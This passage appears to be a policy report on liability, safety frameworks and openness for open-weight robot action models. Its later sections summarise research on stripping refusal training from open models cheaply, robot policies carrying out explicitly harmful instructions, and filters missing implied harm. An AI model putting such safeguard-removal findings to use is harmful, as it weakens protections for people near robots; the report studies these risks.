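Companies have less certainty, because a free product can still be commercial. The recitals give the example of products that a firm supplies in a sponsoring campaign. Physical Intelligence charged nothing for π0.5, but it had invited firms to become partners when it released π0 and now sells access to newer models. A court might see the free model as research or as advertising. NVIDIA is more exposed to liability, since it promotes GR00T N1.7 for factory use and earns its money from the hardware that runs it.

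A release could also lose the exclusion because of the personal data its supplier collects or the terms of its licence. Supplying software in exchange for personal data counts as commercial, unless the supplier uses the data only to improve the software's security, compatibility or interoperability. NVIDIA collects personal details before people can download GR00T's backbone, so the exclusion could depend on how it uses them. The licence must also let anyone run, change and share the software. The research-only terms on GR00T N1 don't allow this, and Google's list of forbidden uses makes it doubtful whether π0.5 meets the requirement.

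Finally, the worker would have to show that the model itself was defective and made the arm defective. Physical Intelligence would have two good replies:

- The cause was the arm's design. The maker chose the force limit and added nothing to detect that a camera had moved. A component maker is not liable if it proves that the finished product's design caused the defect.
- The defect probably arose after publication, when the maker fine-tuned the model. This is weaker if the original π0.5 had the same sensitivity to camera position.

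Even so, a publisher is worth suing if the robot maker goes bankrupt, because the Directive lets the worker recover the whole sum from any one of several liable companies. That company must then pursue the others for their shares.

### The hosting website

Hugging Face would probably owe the worker nothing for hosting another company's model. European Union law treats an online marketplace like a distributor only if it appears to supply the product or control its supplier, and then fails to identify a responsible company within a month. Hugging Face normally shows who uploaded each model.

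If the robot maker had used a fine-tuned π0.5 that someone uploaded anonymously, the worker could not sue the uploader. She might argue that Hugging Face had distributed the file, but the exclusion for non-commercial software would often defeat that claim, since a hobbyist's upload is not on the market. She could still sue the robot maker, which is liable for free components it chose to build into a commercial product.

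Hugging Face has more responsibility for models it publishes under its own name, such as SmolVLA, than for models that others upload. If a mistake in its LeRobot version of π0.5 caused an injury, Hugging Face could not claim to be only the host.

In the United States, the federal law Section 230 generally prevents people from suing a website as the publisher of someone else's information. It would probably help protect Hugging Face when it hosts other people's weights, though courts have not clearly settled whether a model is "information" in that sense. It would not cover Hugging Face's own models, such as SmolVLA.

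### The employer

The warehouse was careless to switch off the light curtain, but the worker may be unable to sue it. In Germany, statutory accident insurance pays for injuries at work and bars most claims against the employer unless the employer caused the injury deliberately. Most American states have a similar system, workers' compensation, which pays without proof of fault and usually rules out a negligence claim against the employer.

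Both systems leave other companies open to claims, so they steer lawsuits towards the robot maker. In the European Union, an insurer that has taken over the worker's rights can bring a claim in her place. The maker may then try to recover part of the money from the warehouse under national law.

An employer can also become a manufacturer. If the warehouse retrained the arm to hand parcels to people, it would change the arm's purpose and add a new danger. If the maker had not foreseen this in its risk assessment, the change would probably be a "substantial modification". The warehouse would then be liable as a manufacturer once it put the altered arm into service, except for parts the change did not affect. Open weights make this more likely because the warehouse can retrain the arm without asking anyone.

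### What the machinery rules and the AI Act require

The worker's claim is easier if the arm broke a mandatory safety rule. Several European rules start at different times:

| Date | Rule | Effect on the packing arm |
|---|---|---|
| 9 December 2026 | Product Liability Directive | Governs claims over arms sold from this date |
| 20 January 2027 | Machinery Regulation | Sets the safety requirements for new arms |
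| 2 December 2027 | AI Act duties for high-risk uses, such as recruitment | None, unless the system also does something like assessing staff |
| 2 August 2028 | AI Act duties for AI in regulated products, and the deadline for AI requirements in the machinery rules | New arms must meet the added machinery requirements |

The 2026 amendments, known as the Digital Omnibus, set the last two dates. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) also removed machinery from the products to which the AI Act's high-risk duties apply directly. The European Commission must instead write equivalent requirements into the Machinery Regulation. EUROGIP, a French body that studies workplace risks, notes in its summary *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) that the effect will depend on what the Commission writes.

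The arm in the example therefore goes on sale before any of the AI-specific requirements exist. Its maker still has to assess the risks and make the whole machine safe, including its software. The maker cannot pass that duty to Physical Intelligence, which has never examined the arm.

The future requirements will cover high-risk AI that is either a safety component or the machine itself. An AI system that only automates work is not a safety component unless its failure would endanger health and safety. *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*, by the law firm Paul, Weiss, likewise advises developers to consider realistic failures as well as a system's stated purpose. A VLA that swings a strong arm near people could fail dangerously, which gives makers a legal reason to keep the force limit outside the model. The arm is high-risk only if the law also requires an outside body to assess it. The Machinery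 Regulation requires this when "self-evolving" machine learning performs a safety function, but it is unclear whether "self-evolving" covers a model whose weights stay fixed after sale.

### Whether a VLA is a general-purpose AI model

The AI Act also puts duties on the developers of general-purpose AI models, such as large language models. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model normally qualifies if its training took more than $10^{23}$ calculations and it can generate language or turn text into images or video.

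The calculation limit would be a close call for some VLAs. NVIDIA's energy estimate for GR00T N1.7 assumes 256 processors running for 120 hours. If each could do $10^{15}$ calculations a second, the most they could have done is

$$256 \times 120 \times 3600 \times 10^{15} \approx 1.1 \times 10^{23}$$

Training runs usually achieve less than half of a chip's peak speed, so the true figure was probably below the limit. Adding the compute used to train the backbone could put the total above it.

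The second part is clearer, because π0, SmolVLA and GR00T N1.7 output movements, not text, pictures or video. The Commission's examples of models outside the definition include those that only play video games or simulate physical systems, even if their training compute is ten times the threshold. So today's ordinary VLAs probably do not qualify. However, the guidelines are not binding, and the Commission says a model that fails the test could still qualify if it can do an unusually wide range of tasks. A much more capable VLA might qualify that way.

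World action models such as Praxis-1 and GR00T 2 come closer to meeting the test because they also predict video. If either can generate that video from a written instruction, it could meet the output part of the test. Runway could reply that predicting what a robot will see is a narrow skill.

If Praxis-1 did qualify, the European Commission would exempt Runway from three duties because the model has an open-source Apache licence: keeping technical documentation for regulators, giving documentation to companies that build on the model, and appointing a representative in the EU. Runway would still need a copyright policy and a public summary of its training data, which it did not list in its release. The Commission enforces these duties with fines from 2 August 2026, according to its *General FAQ*.

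The exemptions have limits:

- A research-only licence, like the one on GR00T N1, does not qualify.
- Proportionate safety restrictions on use are acceptable, so a ban on dangerous uses need not disqualify a licence.
- Collecting users' personal data counts as a form of payment unless it serves only the model's security.
- The most powerful models, which the Commission presumes to include any trained with more than $10^{25}$ calculations, get no exemption.

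The robot maker in the example would not become the provider of a general-purpose model by fine-tuning one. The Commission's usual threshold is a third of the calculations used to train the original model, or normally a third of $10^{23}$ calculations if the modifier cannot know or estimate that number. A hundred hours on one fast graphics card uses about 1% of the latter limit.

This does not determine whether the worker is compensated, because the guidelines do not apply to liability law. A publisher that is not subject to these duties can still face a claim over a defective product.

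### The same injury in the United States

Each American state has its own liability rules, but the worker would normally bring two kinds of claim. In a negligence claim, she argues that a company failed to take reasonable care. In a strict product-liability claim, she argues that a commercial seller supplied a defective product, regardless of how careful the seller was.

Both work well against the robot maker. In *MacPherson v. Buick* (1916), New York's highest court held Buick liable to a driver injured by a defective wheel that another company had made, because Buick could have found the defect by inspecting the wheel. A robot maker that installs a downloaded model without testing how the robot behaves near people is in a similar position.

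Strict liability is a poor fit for publishers of free weights. It usually applies to companies that sell or otherwise commercially distribute products, and courts disagree about when software is a product. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), a federal appeals court rejected a strict liability claim against the publisher of a mushroom guide whose readers fell seriously ill. The court held that the ideas in a book are not a product, but suggested that software might be one. Weights that control a robot seem closer to software than to a book.

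A component supplier is generally liable only if the part itself was defective, or if the supplier took a substantial part in building it into the finished product. *Garcia v. Character Technologies* shows how this might apply to AI. A mother sued over the suicide of her son, who had used a chatbot. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let her product claims go ahead, including one against Google as an alleged component supplier. The parties agreed to settle in early 2026, so no jury decided the claims. A company that only uploads weights plays a smaller part than the mother alleged Google did. Helping a customer adapt the model, as Physical Intelligence offers to do, would bring the company's role closer to the one alleged against Google.

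A negligence claim does not require a sale. A publisher that knew its model swung the arm violently after a certain camera error, and warned no one, could be liable even if the model was free. The injured worker would have to show that the publisher should have foreseen the harm and that its failure to warn caused it. The publisher would blame the robot maker for missing safeguards. Juries can divide responsibility among several parties. In 2025, a jury assigned Tesla a third of the blame for a fatal crash involving its Autopilot system and assigned the rest to the driver.

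Since January 2026, a California law has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that it caused the harm autonomously. They can still dispute causation and fault. In September 2025, Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act, which would treat AI systems as products under federal law, but Congress does not appear to have passed it. There appears to be no reported American case in which someone injured by a robot sued the publisher of its open weights.

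China's Civil Code makes producers liable for harm from defective products. Its Product Quality Law defines products as goods made or processed for sale, so the law would cover the robot maker, but the publisher of a free model could argue that it sold nothing.

### What a disclaimer does against a stranger

The injured worker has never seen the model's licence. Developers use three kinds of text to protect themselves from liability, and each affects her claim differently.

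An "as is" clause, like the one in Apache 2.0, limits what the robot maker can claim from the publisher, but it does not bind an injured worker. The European Union forbids companies from using contracts to limit their liability to an injured person, and American courts generally don't let a seller's disclaimer block a physical injury claim by someone who wasn't party to the sale.

An indemnity determines who bears the cost after the worker has won. Suppose a court ordered NVIDIA to pay her €200,000 over an arm that ran GR00T N1.7. If NVIDIA's own licence governed the weights and the robot maker had accepted it, NVIDIA could demand that money back from the maker. The indemnity is worth little if the maker is insolvent, which is also when the worker is most likely to sue NVIDIA. EU law expressly protects small software suppliers whose customers have agreed not to seek reimbursement from them.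 NVIDIA is too large for that protection and would have to rely on ordinary contract law.

A warning such as "not for mission-critical use" can help the publisher a little. It supports the argument that the robot maker knew the model's limits and should have added safeguards, and in an American negligence case it is evidence that the publisher took care. But the European Union does not accept that a warning alone makes a defective product safe, and it expects manufacturers to plan for predictable mistakes such as a lapse of concentration.

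A publisher's marketing can also affect its liability. NVIDIA warns users of GR00T N1.7 to add guardrails, but it also advertises the model for factories. A court that assesses a product by how its maker presents it could give the advertisement as much weight as the warning. A more specific warning would be more useful, for example that the arm may miss by several centimetres if a camera moves, so the controller must cap its force.

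### Does the law favour publishing or withholding?

European law removes most of the liability risk for a university or non-profit that publishes a VLA under a truly open licence. A developer that uses a research-only licence loses the open-source protections, and one that adds safety restrictions may lose them too unless it keeps the restrictions narrow.

Publishing weights gives a company better legal defences than hosting the model, but only hosting lets it choose its customers, charge enough to cover insurance and cut off a robot after the first accident. A company that hosts its model is still subject to product liability, since the EU covers software that customers reach over a network. If the packing arm ran π0.7 through Physical Intelligence's API, the company would be supplying a commercial product and could not rely on the open-source exclusion. It would also find it harder to argue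 that the defect arose after the model had left its control, because it could update the model at any time.

Developers can avoid the risk only by keeping a model entirely private. Google's tester programme reduces it in practice, because testers who cannot sell robots will put fewer of them near strangers.

Liability has probably had little influence on decisions about releasing weights so far. Physical Intelligence, NVIDIA, Hugging Face and Runway have not given it as a reason for their choices, and Google has spoken of safety in general terms. Liability could have more influence after the first judgment against a publisher, or if insurers begin asking robot makers which model they use. The law already gives developers a reason to test for predictable failures and report them with the weights, since a publisher that hid a known fault would have the weakest defence.

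## Robot capabilities in frontier developers' safety frameworks

Liability law mostly takes effect after a robot has hurt someone, but frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models, have also written rules for themselves that apply before release. These frontier safety frameworks list dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and the safeguards the developer will add when a model acquires one. None of the five frameworks compared here appears to set a threshold for what a model can do with a robot.

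Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) works in a fairly typical way:

1. Staff work out how a model could cause severe harm and define the minimum abilities it would need. Google DeepMind calls this a Critical Capability Level.
2. They test a new model for those abilities before its first release outside the company.
3. If the model reaches an alert threshold, slightly below the critical level, they plan a response.
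4. They add safeguards, such as monitoring users and protecting the weights from theft.
5. An internal body decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes frontier developers' safety frameworks as a foundation for California's SB-53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act. A gap in the frameworks can therefore carry over into rules that rely on them.

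The table compares Google DeepMind's framework with OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* and NVIDIA's *Frontier AI Risk Assessment*.

| Developer | Version | Main capability areas | Robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | 3.1, April 2026 | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyber attacks; harmful manipulation; AI research and misalignment | Not mentioned |
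| OpenAI | 2, April 2025 | Biological and chemical; cybersecurity; AI self-improvement | Not among its capability categories |
| Anthropic | 3.4, July 2026 | Chemical and biological weapons; automated AI research | No threshold apparent |
| Meta | Second version, April 2026 | Help with threat scenarios that could end in catastrophe | No threshold apparent |
| NVIDIA | Undated | Cyber attacks; mass-casualty weapons; manipulation; large-scale discrimination | No threshold apparent |

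OpenAI (2026) confirmed in May that its 2025 framework was still the foundation of its approach. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* introduced a list of capabilities that the company studies but does not yet track. The list includes long-range autonomy, self-replication and nuclear weapons, but not robots.

### Google's robot models and its own framework

Google DeepMind's model card for Gemini Robotics ER 2, its current reasoning model for robots, does not mention the company's Frontier Safety Framework. The card refers readers to the model card for Gemini 3.5 Flash, the general model ER 2 is built on, for limitations and most rules on use. For risks, it relies on analysis in *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025), a technical report on an older generation. By contrast, Google DeepMind published a separate document, the *Gemini 3 Pro FSF Report*, assessing that general model against the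 framework.

The framework's definitions may explain the difference. Google DeepMind counts two versions as the same model if their basic abilities come mainly from one foundational training run. Under that definition, ER 2 is probably a version of Gemini 3.5 Flash, and the company would reassess it only after a material increase in capability. It looks for such increases partly in general benchmark scores, which a better understanding of a robot's surroundings might barely raise.

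The framework covers models whose reasoning and agentic abilities come close to or exceed those of Google's other models, so the action models probably fall outside it. Gemini Robotics On-Device outputs only movements, so it would be unlikely to qualify however well it controlled an arm.

Under its safety framework, Google can skip the capability assessment when it releases a model to a few trusted testers, provided an internal body finds the remaining risk acceptable. Releasing a robot model only to these testers could therefore reduce both the danger and the testing required before release. Google may have assessed its robot models against the framework without publishing the result.

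### NVIDIA's risk scores and GR00T

NVIDIA gives each model a risk score that determines who must approve it. An independent committee must approve a detailed risk assessment for models at the highest level, MR5, and the head of the business unit must do so at MR4. The score appears to depend partly on how far a model acts without a user's approval. GR00T would presumably score high on that criterion, because it sends dozens of commands a second and nobody approves them individually.

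There appears to be no public record that NVIDIA scored GR00T. NVIDIA's work on robot safety is mostly functional safety engineering. It is extending Halos, a safety system it developed for self-driving cars, to robots, and says it has already put more than 18,000 engineering years into vehicle safety. Such a system can help a manufacturer prevent malfunctions in a finished machine, but it does much less to prevent deliberate misuse.

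### What decides a release instead

Google DeepMind, NVIDIA and Physical Intelligence have not published a level of robot ability at which they would stop a release. They have based release decisions on other grounds, such as Google DeepMind's internal review, the data licences behind NVIDIA's early ban on commercial use and the convenience of Physical Intelligence's API.

Most publishers of open robot models do not seem to have a safety framework that could cover robot capabilities. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers with such frameworks, in versions that predate the 2026 rewrites. The list includes NVIDIA but not Physical Intelligence, Hugging Face, Runway, Xiaomi or X Square Robot.

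### Why robots have no threshold

According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, OpenAI's framework covers a capability only if the danger is plausible, measurable, severe, novel, and either immediate or irreversible. OpenAI defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

A robot arm can hurt only people within its reach. Copying a model costs almost nothing, but harming thousands of people would take a large fleet of robots, or one robot doing something unusually dangerous, such as growing a pathogen. The danger is also not obviously new, since attackers can already use drones and remote control.

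A robot threshold might also have little effect at Google. In judging whether a release is acceptable, the company considers whether similar models are already public with weaker safeguards. π0.5 and Xiaomi-Robotics-1 are free to download, so Google could argue that releasing a comparable model of its own would add little risk.

These are good reasons not to treat today's VLAs like biological weapons, but they depend on conditions that could change. If a manufacturer sold thousands of identical humanoids, one faulty or malicious update could reach all of them. Frameworks set alert thresholds early because capabilities can grow between tests, and that reasoning applies even more strongly to openly released weights, which nobody can recall.

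Developers also choose how severe a harm must be for their frameworks to cover it. In April 2026 Google added Tracked Capability Levels for harm that is significant but not severe. It has defined them only for weapons of mass destruction and misalignment, but a robot model that could help someone injure dozens of people would fall in the same range of severity.

A separate robot category may be unnecessary for the worst cases. Google already aims to test models together with the tools people are likely to add to them. It could include a robot arm when testing whether a model helps with biological weapons, since a text-only test would miss any help with manual work.

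### Language models that program and steer robots

Frontier developers may first become involved with robots through their language models, which can now write robot software. In *Project Fetch* (2025), Anthropic randomly split eight of its researchers and engineers, none with extensive robotics experience, into two teams. Each team had to program a robot dog to fetch a beach ball, but only one could use Claude, Anthropic's language model.

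The team with Claude completed seven of eight tasks, and the other team completed six. On the tasks both finished, the team with Claude took about half as long. Claude helped most with connecting a laptop to the robot and its sensors. Incorrect information online led the other team to abandon the easiest way to connect, and the organisers eventually gave that team a hint. Neither team got its robot to fetch the ball by itself.

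There was also a small safety incident that day. The team with Claude told its robot to walk at one metre per second for five seconds, although the other team's table was less than five metres away. An organiser grabbed the robot and switched it off.

Anthropic later ran a second round without the teams. Ilie, Freeman and Troy (2026), in *Project Fetch*, gave a newer model, Claude Opus 4.7, the programming tasks to do alone. A researcher only plugged in the laptop, entered the first prompt and approved commands. On the four tasks that both human teams had completed, the times were:

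| Who did the work | Total time |
|---|---|
| Team without Claude | 361 minutes |
| Team with Claude Opus 4.1 | 181 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.7 alone, average of three runs | 9 minutes 35 seconds |

Opus 4.7 still could not control the robot well enough to bring the ball back. The comparison also involved only two teams of four Anthropic employees working for one day. But the gap is too wide for the choice of volunteers to explain much of it, and it shows that getting an unfamiliar robot to accept commands is no longer much of an obstacle.

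Moving the robot's body is harder for language models. *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve of them with different kinds of control over simulated robots. On LIBERO kitchen tasks, models that issued every arm movement themselves completed between 0% and 5.5% of attempts. No model got a collapsed humanoid to stand up. For the legged robots, the researchers paused the simulator while the model generated each command, because real-time control would need about 83 commands a second and the models produce fewer than one.

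Performance rose sharply when the language model supervised MolmoAct, an open VLA, and could accept, change or replace its proposed movements. On the standard tasks, the pair did worse than MolmoAct alone, mainly because the language models overrode good suggestions. But on three new tasks that MolmoAct never completed alone, the strongest model, Claude Mythos Preview, solved a significant share. With only 36 trials per model, the size of the improvement is uncertain. An open VLA can increase what a general model can do physically, and Berman and colleagues warn that testing a model in isolation will understate its abilities.

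In Anthropic and Andon Labs' *Project Pilot*, Andon Labs tested whether fifteen language models could use a drone to find a particular person in an office and follow them, a task with obvious potential for abuse. The company split the task into five parts, including mapping the office, planning a route and recognising the target, and had people working with coding agents set a baseline for each.

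Claude Fable 5, the best-performing model, met the standard on four of the five parts in its best simulated run and on an average of three across runs. On the real drone, it followed a person more closely than the reference program did. But its map was poor, so it steered into a wall and could not fly between rooms. The leading models' average performance trailed their best runs by about six months.

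The cost of machines may hold robots back longer than software does. Anthropic reports that robots can already do three-quarters of physical job tasks, mostly in limited settings, but are cost-competitive for only 0.3% of them.

### What an embodied threshold could measure

No frontier developer appears to have adopted a threshold for embodied capability, meaning what a model can do by controlling a machine. Anthropic has come close to proposing one. After the first Project Fetch experiment, it recommended monitoring models' skill with robots if the models approach Anthropic's threshold for automating AI research, because that skill might then improve abruptly. It did not say what level of skill would trigger a safeguard.

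Project Pilot offers a capability threshold that a model would reach once it matched the human-and-AI standard on every part of the job. Anthropic and Andon Labs expect pressure to remove human oversight at about that point. A model's average run would be a better test than its best run, because one lucky flight is weak evidence of what the model does reliably.

According to the Gemini 3 Pro report, Google DeepMind assesses AI's effect on cyber attacks by asking experts to estimate the cost of each step of past attacks, then judging how far AI could reduce it. Developers could also use this method to compare the cost of a burglary or an act of sabotage with and without a robot policy.

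A simpler candidate is reliable success at unfamiliar tasks without fine-tuning. An attacker who cannot rehearse needs this ability, and it is fairly easy to measure. Suppose the threshold is 96.5%, roughly the success rate needed for three dependable steps in a row. If a model truly performed that well, the chance of five or more failures in 20 independent attempts would be

$$\sum_{k=5}^{20} \binom{20}{k}\, 0.035^k\, 0.965^{20-k} \approx 0.0005$$

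Five failures in 20 attempts would therefore be enough to show that a model was below the threshold. Praxis-1 fails more than half its attempts on RoboLab, so a short test would probably be enough to show that today's open models are below it. Developers would need many more attempts only when a model came close to 96.5%. The tasks would have to be new each time, because a developer can train on a public benchmark.

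However, the measure has serious weaknesses, including that it can miss models that learn quickly. In NVIDIA's tests, GR00T 2 improved sharply after five short demonstrations, and even a smaller improvement would help an attacker with brief access to a site.

The result also depends on what else is controlling the robot. MolmoAct alone would have scored zero on Berman and colleagues' three new tasks, but a language model released later could complete some of them with MolmoAct's help. Once a developer publishes the weights, it cannot control which supervising model people add.

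A high score does not show that a model is dangerous. Most robotics companies want to sell an arm that can put away any dish without practice, so a threshold that blocked the release of every model scoring above 96.5% would mainly stop useful robots.

The measure would work better as an alert. A developer could give the model up to five demonstrations, pair it with a strong language model and test it on new tasks. A high score would lead to a closer and more expensive study, such as a controlled trial with novices. For open weights, that study has to come before publication. Google could run it during a tester programme, but a company that publishes weights on the day it announces the model would have to delay the release.

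Google DeepMind warns that some safeguards lose much of their social value unless the whole industry adopts them, and robot models are a clear example. If Google applied a safety test to its models and Xiaomi did not, an attacker would download Xiaomi's model instead. Hugging Face, which hosts many of these models, could ask every publisher to put the test result on the model card, beside the licence.

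## Which arguments about open language models hold for robot policies

Some worry that if Google tested its model more strictly, an attacker would download Xiaomi's instead. This worry comes from an older dispute over open language models. Both sides have gathered a good deal of evidence, but very little of it concerns robots.

### From the NTIA report to late 2026

In July 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a US agency, advised the government to monitor open models but not restrict them for now. NTIA (2024) argued that open weights make AI tools available to small companies, researchers and nonprofits. It found too little evidence either to justify restrictions or to rule them out permanently. It recommended that the government collect evidence, compare it with thresholds and intervene if the marginal risk substantially outweighed the benefit. By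 January 2025 experts broadly agreed that marginal risk was the right measure, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025).

The dispute intensified in July 2026, when the Chinese start-up Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, an open model that rivalled those of Anthropic and OpenAI. Shepard and Eastland report in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei rejects open model ban but calls for testing* that a White House official accused Moonshot of improperly using American models to build Kimi K3, which raised fears of a ban on open models. On 24 July, NVIDIA, Google, OpenAI, Hugging Face, Runway and many others published *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), the letter that Huang promoted, which urges policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions on open models".

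Three days later Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied in Anthropic's *Our position on open-weights models* that his company had never advocated a ban and that he wanted mandatory safety tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) calls Anthropic the industry's clearest public sceptic of open weights at the frontier, so even the sceptics were arguing mainly about testing.

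Few people have asked whether these arguments apply to robots. The July letter does not mention them. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) covers only general-purpose models near the frontier, which excludes today's VLAs. Physical Intelligence has compared robot models with language models, but only to explain the benefits of openness. *Lift, See, Act* (2026), a paper on pretraining robot policies, answers "N/A" to a standard question about safeguards for risky releases, on the grounds that it releases nothing that directly enables misuse. One checklist is weak evidence about a whole field, but anyone comparing robot policies with language models still has to piece together evidence from separate studies.

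### A release cannot be recalled

Nobody in the language model debate seriously disputes that releasing weights is irreversible. Tse and colleagues point out that a developer who keeps a model closed can still open it at any time. Even the companies behind the July letter accept that released weights are "beyond the original developer's control". This also applies to the released weights of π0.5.

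Even when model weights can't be recalled, a company or regulator can sometimes recall the robot that runs them. The maker of a packing arm knows who bought it and can take the arm back or change its firmware, whichever model it runs. Nobody can do that for a chatbot on a private laptop, or for an arm that somebody built at home.

Corrections are harder to deliver to robots than to chatbots. Tse and colleagues note that a fix to an open model works only if its users choose to install it. Someone running an unmodified language model can usually just replace the file, but a robot maker that has fine-tuned π0.5 cannot, because the corrected checkpoint lacks that fine-tuning. The maker would have to fine-tune again, retest the arm and update every arm it had sold. Many firms would probably skip the update if their robots were already working.

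If Physical Intelligence made π0.5 less sensitive to a moved camera, new projects would get the improvement fairly quickly, but robot arms already packing boxes might never get it. Since many makers start from the same few base models, the old fault could remain in dozens of products. With a hosted model, the company could correct the fault for every customer with one update, although suddenly changing a model while it controls machinery carries its own risk.

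### Safeguards can be trained away

Developers train language models to refuse dangerous requests, but people with the weights can undo that training cheaply. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* collects the evidence. One team removed the safety training from the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2-Chat for under $200 of computing, and another did something similar with only about 100 examples. Fine-tuning on harmless data also weakens refusals. The best methods for making models resist such changes withstand only several hundred steps of hostile fine-tuning, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026).

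This argument applies to robots only if open VLAs have refusals that someone could remove, and none of the openly released VLAs described so far appears to have any.

Karne and Balaji (2026), in *What the Guard Misses, the Robot Executes*, used five simulated kitchen tasks to test whether robot policies respond differently to harmful instructions. They added a reason to each instruction, so that a robot might be told to put cream cheese in a bowl to make a dog sick, and varied how explicit the harm was. π0.5 completed the task in 97.1% of runs when the reason was harmless and in 95.4% when it was explicitly harmful. A version of OpenVLA failed whenever an instruction contained a reason, harmless or not, so its failures on harmful instructions don't show that it recognized the harm.

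Karne and Balaji also tested whether π0.5 retained its backbone's knowledge of harm. A simple classifier reading the internal activity of the backbone, PaliGemma, separated harmful instructions from harmless ones almost perfectly. When the classifier read π0.5 itself, its score fell by 0.20 for implied harm but only 0.03 for explicit harm, on a scale where 1.0 is perfect and 0.5 is guesswork. The developer's own robot training therefore seems to have eroded some of the model's knowledge of harm before any attacker modified it. The measure is imperfect, because counting words separated the two sets nearly as well, and Karne and Balaji tested only two VLAs, both fine-tuned for these simulated tasks.

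Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026) found in *HazardArena* that ordinary fine-tuning on harmless tasks also made four VLAs better at dangerous ones. They built pairs of tasks that need the same movement, one harmless and one dangerous, such as putting a power bank on a tray or on a hot stove, and trained the models only on the harmless versions. As π0's success at one pouring task rose from 0% to 24%, its success at the dangerous version, which involved electronics, rose from 0% to 18%. The same pattern appeared on a real robot arm.

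Some researchers are trying to add refusals:

- Chen and colleagues mixed demonstrations of refusing into the training data in equal numbers. The models learned to react to surface features and got confused when the safe and unsafe versions looked or sounded alike.
- *Teaching Vision-Language-Action Models to Stop Safely* (2026) reports that several policies which avoid a prohibited task from the start will still finish it if they take over partway through.
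- *Learning What to Say to Your VLA* (2026) leaves the VLA unchanged and puts a separate language model in front of it that can refuse. Anyone who downloads the VLA can leave that layer out.

Filters that check instructions before they reach the robot do not solve this problem either. Karne and Balaji tested three, which caught 92% to 98% of explicitly harmful requests but at most 6% of those that only implied harm. Human readers recognised the harmful intent in 82% of the implied requests.

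The argument that open weights let users remove a model's refusals gives little reason to withhold today's VLAs, because they have no refusals to remove. They lack this protection even when their weights are withheld. The argument does apply to open language models that control a robot directly, as in Tang and colleagues' work, if those models refuse harmful requests when released.

The argument that fine-tuning can weaken an open model's safeguards could become stronger for VLAs than it was for chatbots. Many people run a language model as downloaded, but nearly every user of π0 or GR00T has to fine-tune it first. If a future VLA came with trained refusals, ordinary users might unintentionally weaken them by fine-tuning it to fold towels.

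### Openness helps smaller firms and researchers

NTIA, the companies behind the July letter and Cato Institute's *Open Source AI May Be a Solution, Not a Threat* all make this argument. For language models the evidence is mostly about price and control. Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* explains that any company with servers can offer an open model to its customers, so competition pushes prices towards the cost of computing. The letter adds that customers keep their own data and avoid depending on one supplier.

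Openness has clearly benefited robotics laboratories. The saving is less complete for a small firm, which still has to buy an arm, record demonstrations, test the result and carry the liability. Open weights spare it the cost of pretraining, which it could almost never afford, and newer models reduce some of the remaining work. Runway reports that Praxis-1, fine-tuned for a Google robot absent from its training data, succeeded in 80.0% of attempts on a simulated test, against 52.4% for the policy Google had built for that robot.

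Control over the model matters more for a robot than for a chatbot. An office can usually wait out an hour-long chatbot outage, but a packing line that depends on a hosted policy stops. If the policy's supplier doubles the price or closes, the firm running the line may have to rebuild the system around another model. With Praxis-1, the firm can run the weights on its own hardware or use Reactor, a hosting company that already serves the model.

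So the argument holds for robots, though far fewer people are in a position to benefit.

### Openness spreads power

Tse and colleagues say that open weights spread the ability to develop, govern and benefit from AI beyond a few powerful countries and laboratories. The July letter makes a similar argument about competition, and warns that a handful of closed models would leave everyone dependent on a few points of failure. The evidence for language models is mixed, and the *International AI Safety Report* describes how open weights could either increase or reduce market concentration.

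Access to weights gives people less power in robotics than in language modeling, because they also need hardware. Someone who downloads Praxis-1 but owns no robot gains almost nothing. The companies that make robots, motors and chips keep their position, and open models may even strengthen it. NVIDIA and Unitree, for example, can expect their free models to help sell their hardware.

The argument about dependence holds for robot policies. If most factories and warehouses ran one company's hosted policy, that company, or a government able to compel it, could halt all of them at once. Open weights give a firm a good fallback, even if it normally uses the hosted version. Google signed the July letter praising this kind of customer control, but has not offered the public such control over its robot action models.

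Open release also spreads power to armies, as the history of ArduPilot shows. Amodei is more worried about unpublished models, and suggests that the most dangerous may be one that China trains in secret and gives only to its army for use in drones. If he is right, withholding civilian VLAs would do nothing to prevent the military use he fears most.

### Rivals will publish anyway

A developer that withholds its model achieves little if somebody else releases one just as good. This has often happened with language models. The Singapore Consensus says open models trail the best closed ones by only several months, and the Manhattan Institute describes Chinese models as the global default for open weights.

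Robotics could have differed from language modeling because robot data is scarce. Language model developers can collect text from the web, but somebody has to record a robot's movements, and Xiaomi has not released its 100,000 hours of recordings. A company with the best recordings might therefore keep a skill from becoming publicly available for years.

That barrier seems to be getting lower. Runway reports that web video works as well for pretraining as video of remotely operated robots, although users still need some recordings to adapt the model to a particular robot. If other developers confirm this, the scarcity of robot recordings will protect closed models much less. The head-camera video that NVIDIA has published could also lower the barrier.

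The number of open models matters more for release decisions today. American developers have published π0.5, GR00T N1.7, SmolVLA, MolmoAct 2 and Praxis-1, among others, and at least five Chinese developers have released their own. On RoboLab, Black Forest Labs' FLUX 3 Action (42.9%) and NVIDIA's Cosmos3 Nano (36.8%) are not far behind Praxis-1. Withholding another model of roughly this quality would keep very little from an attacker.

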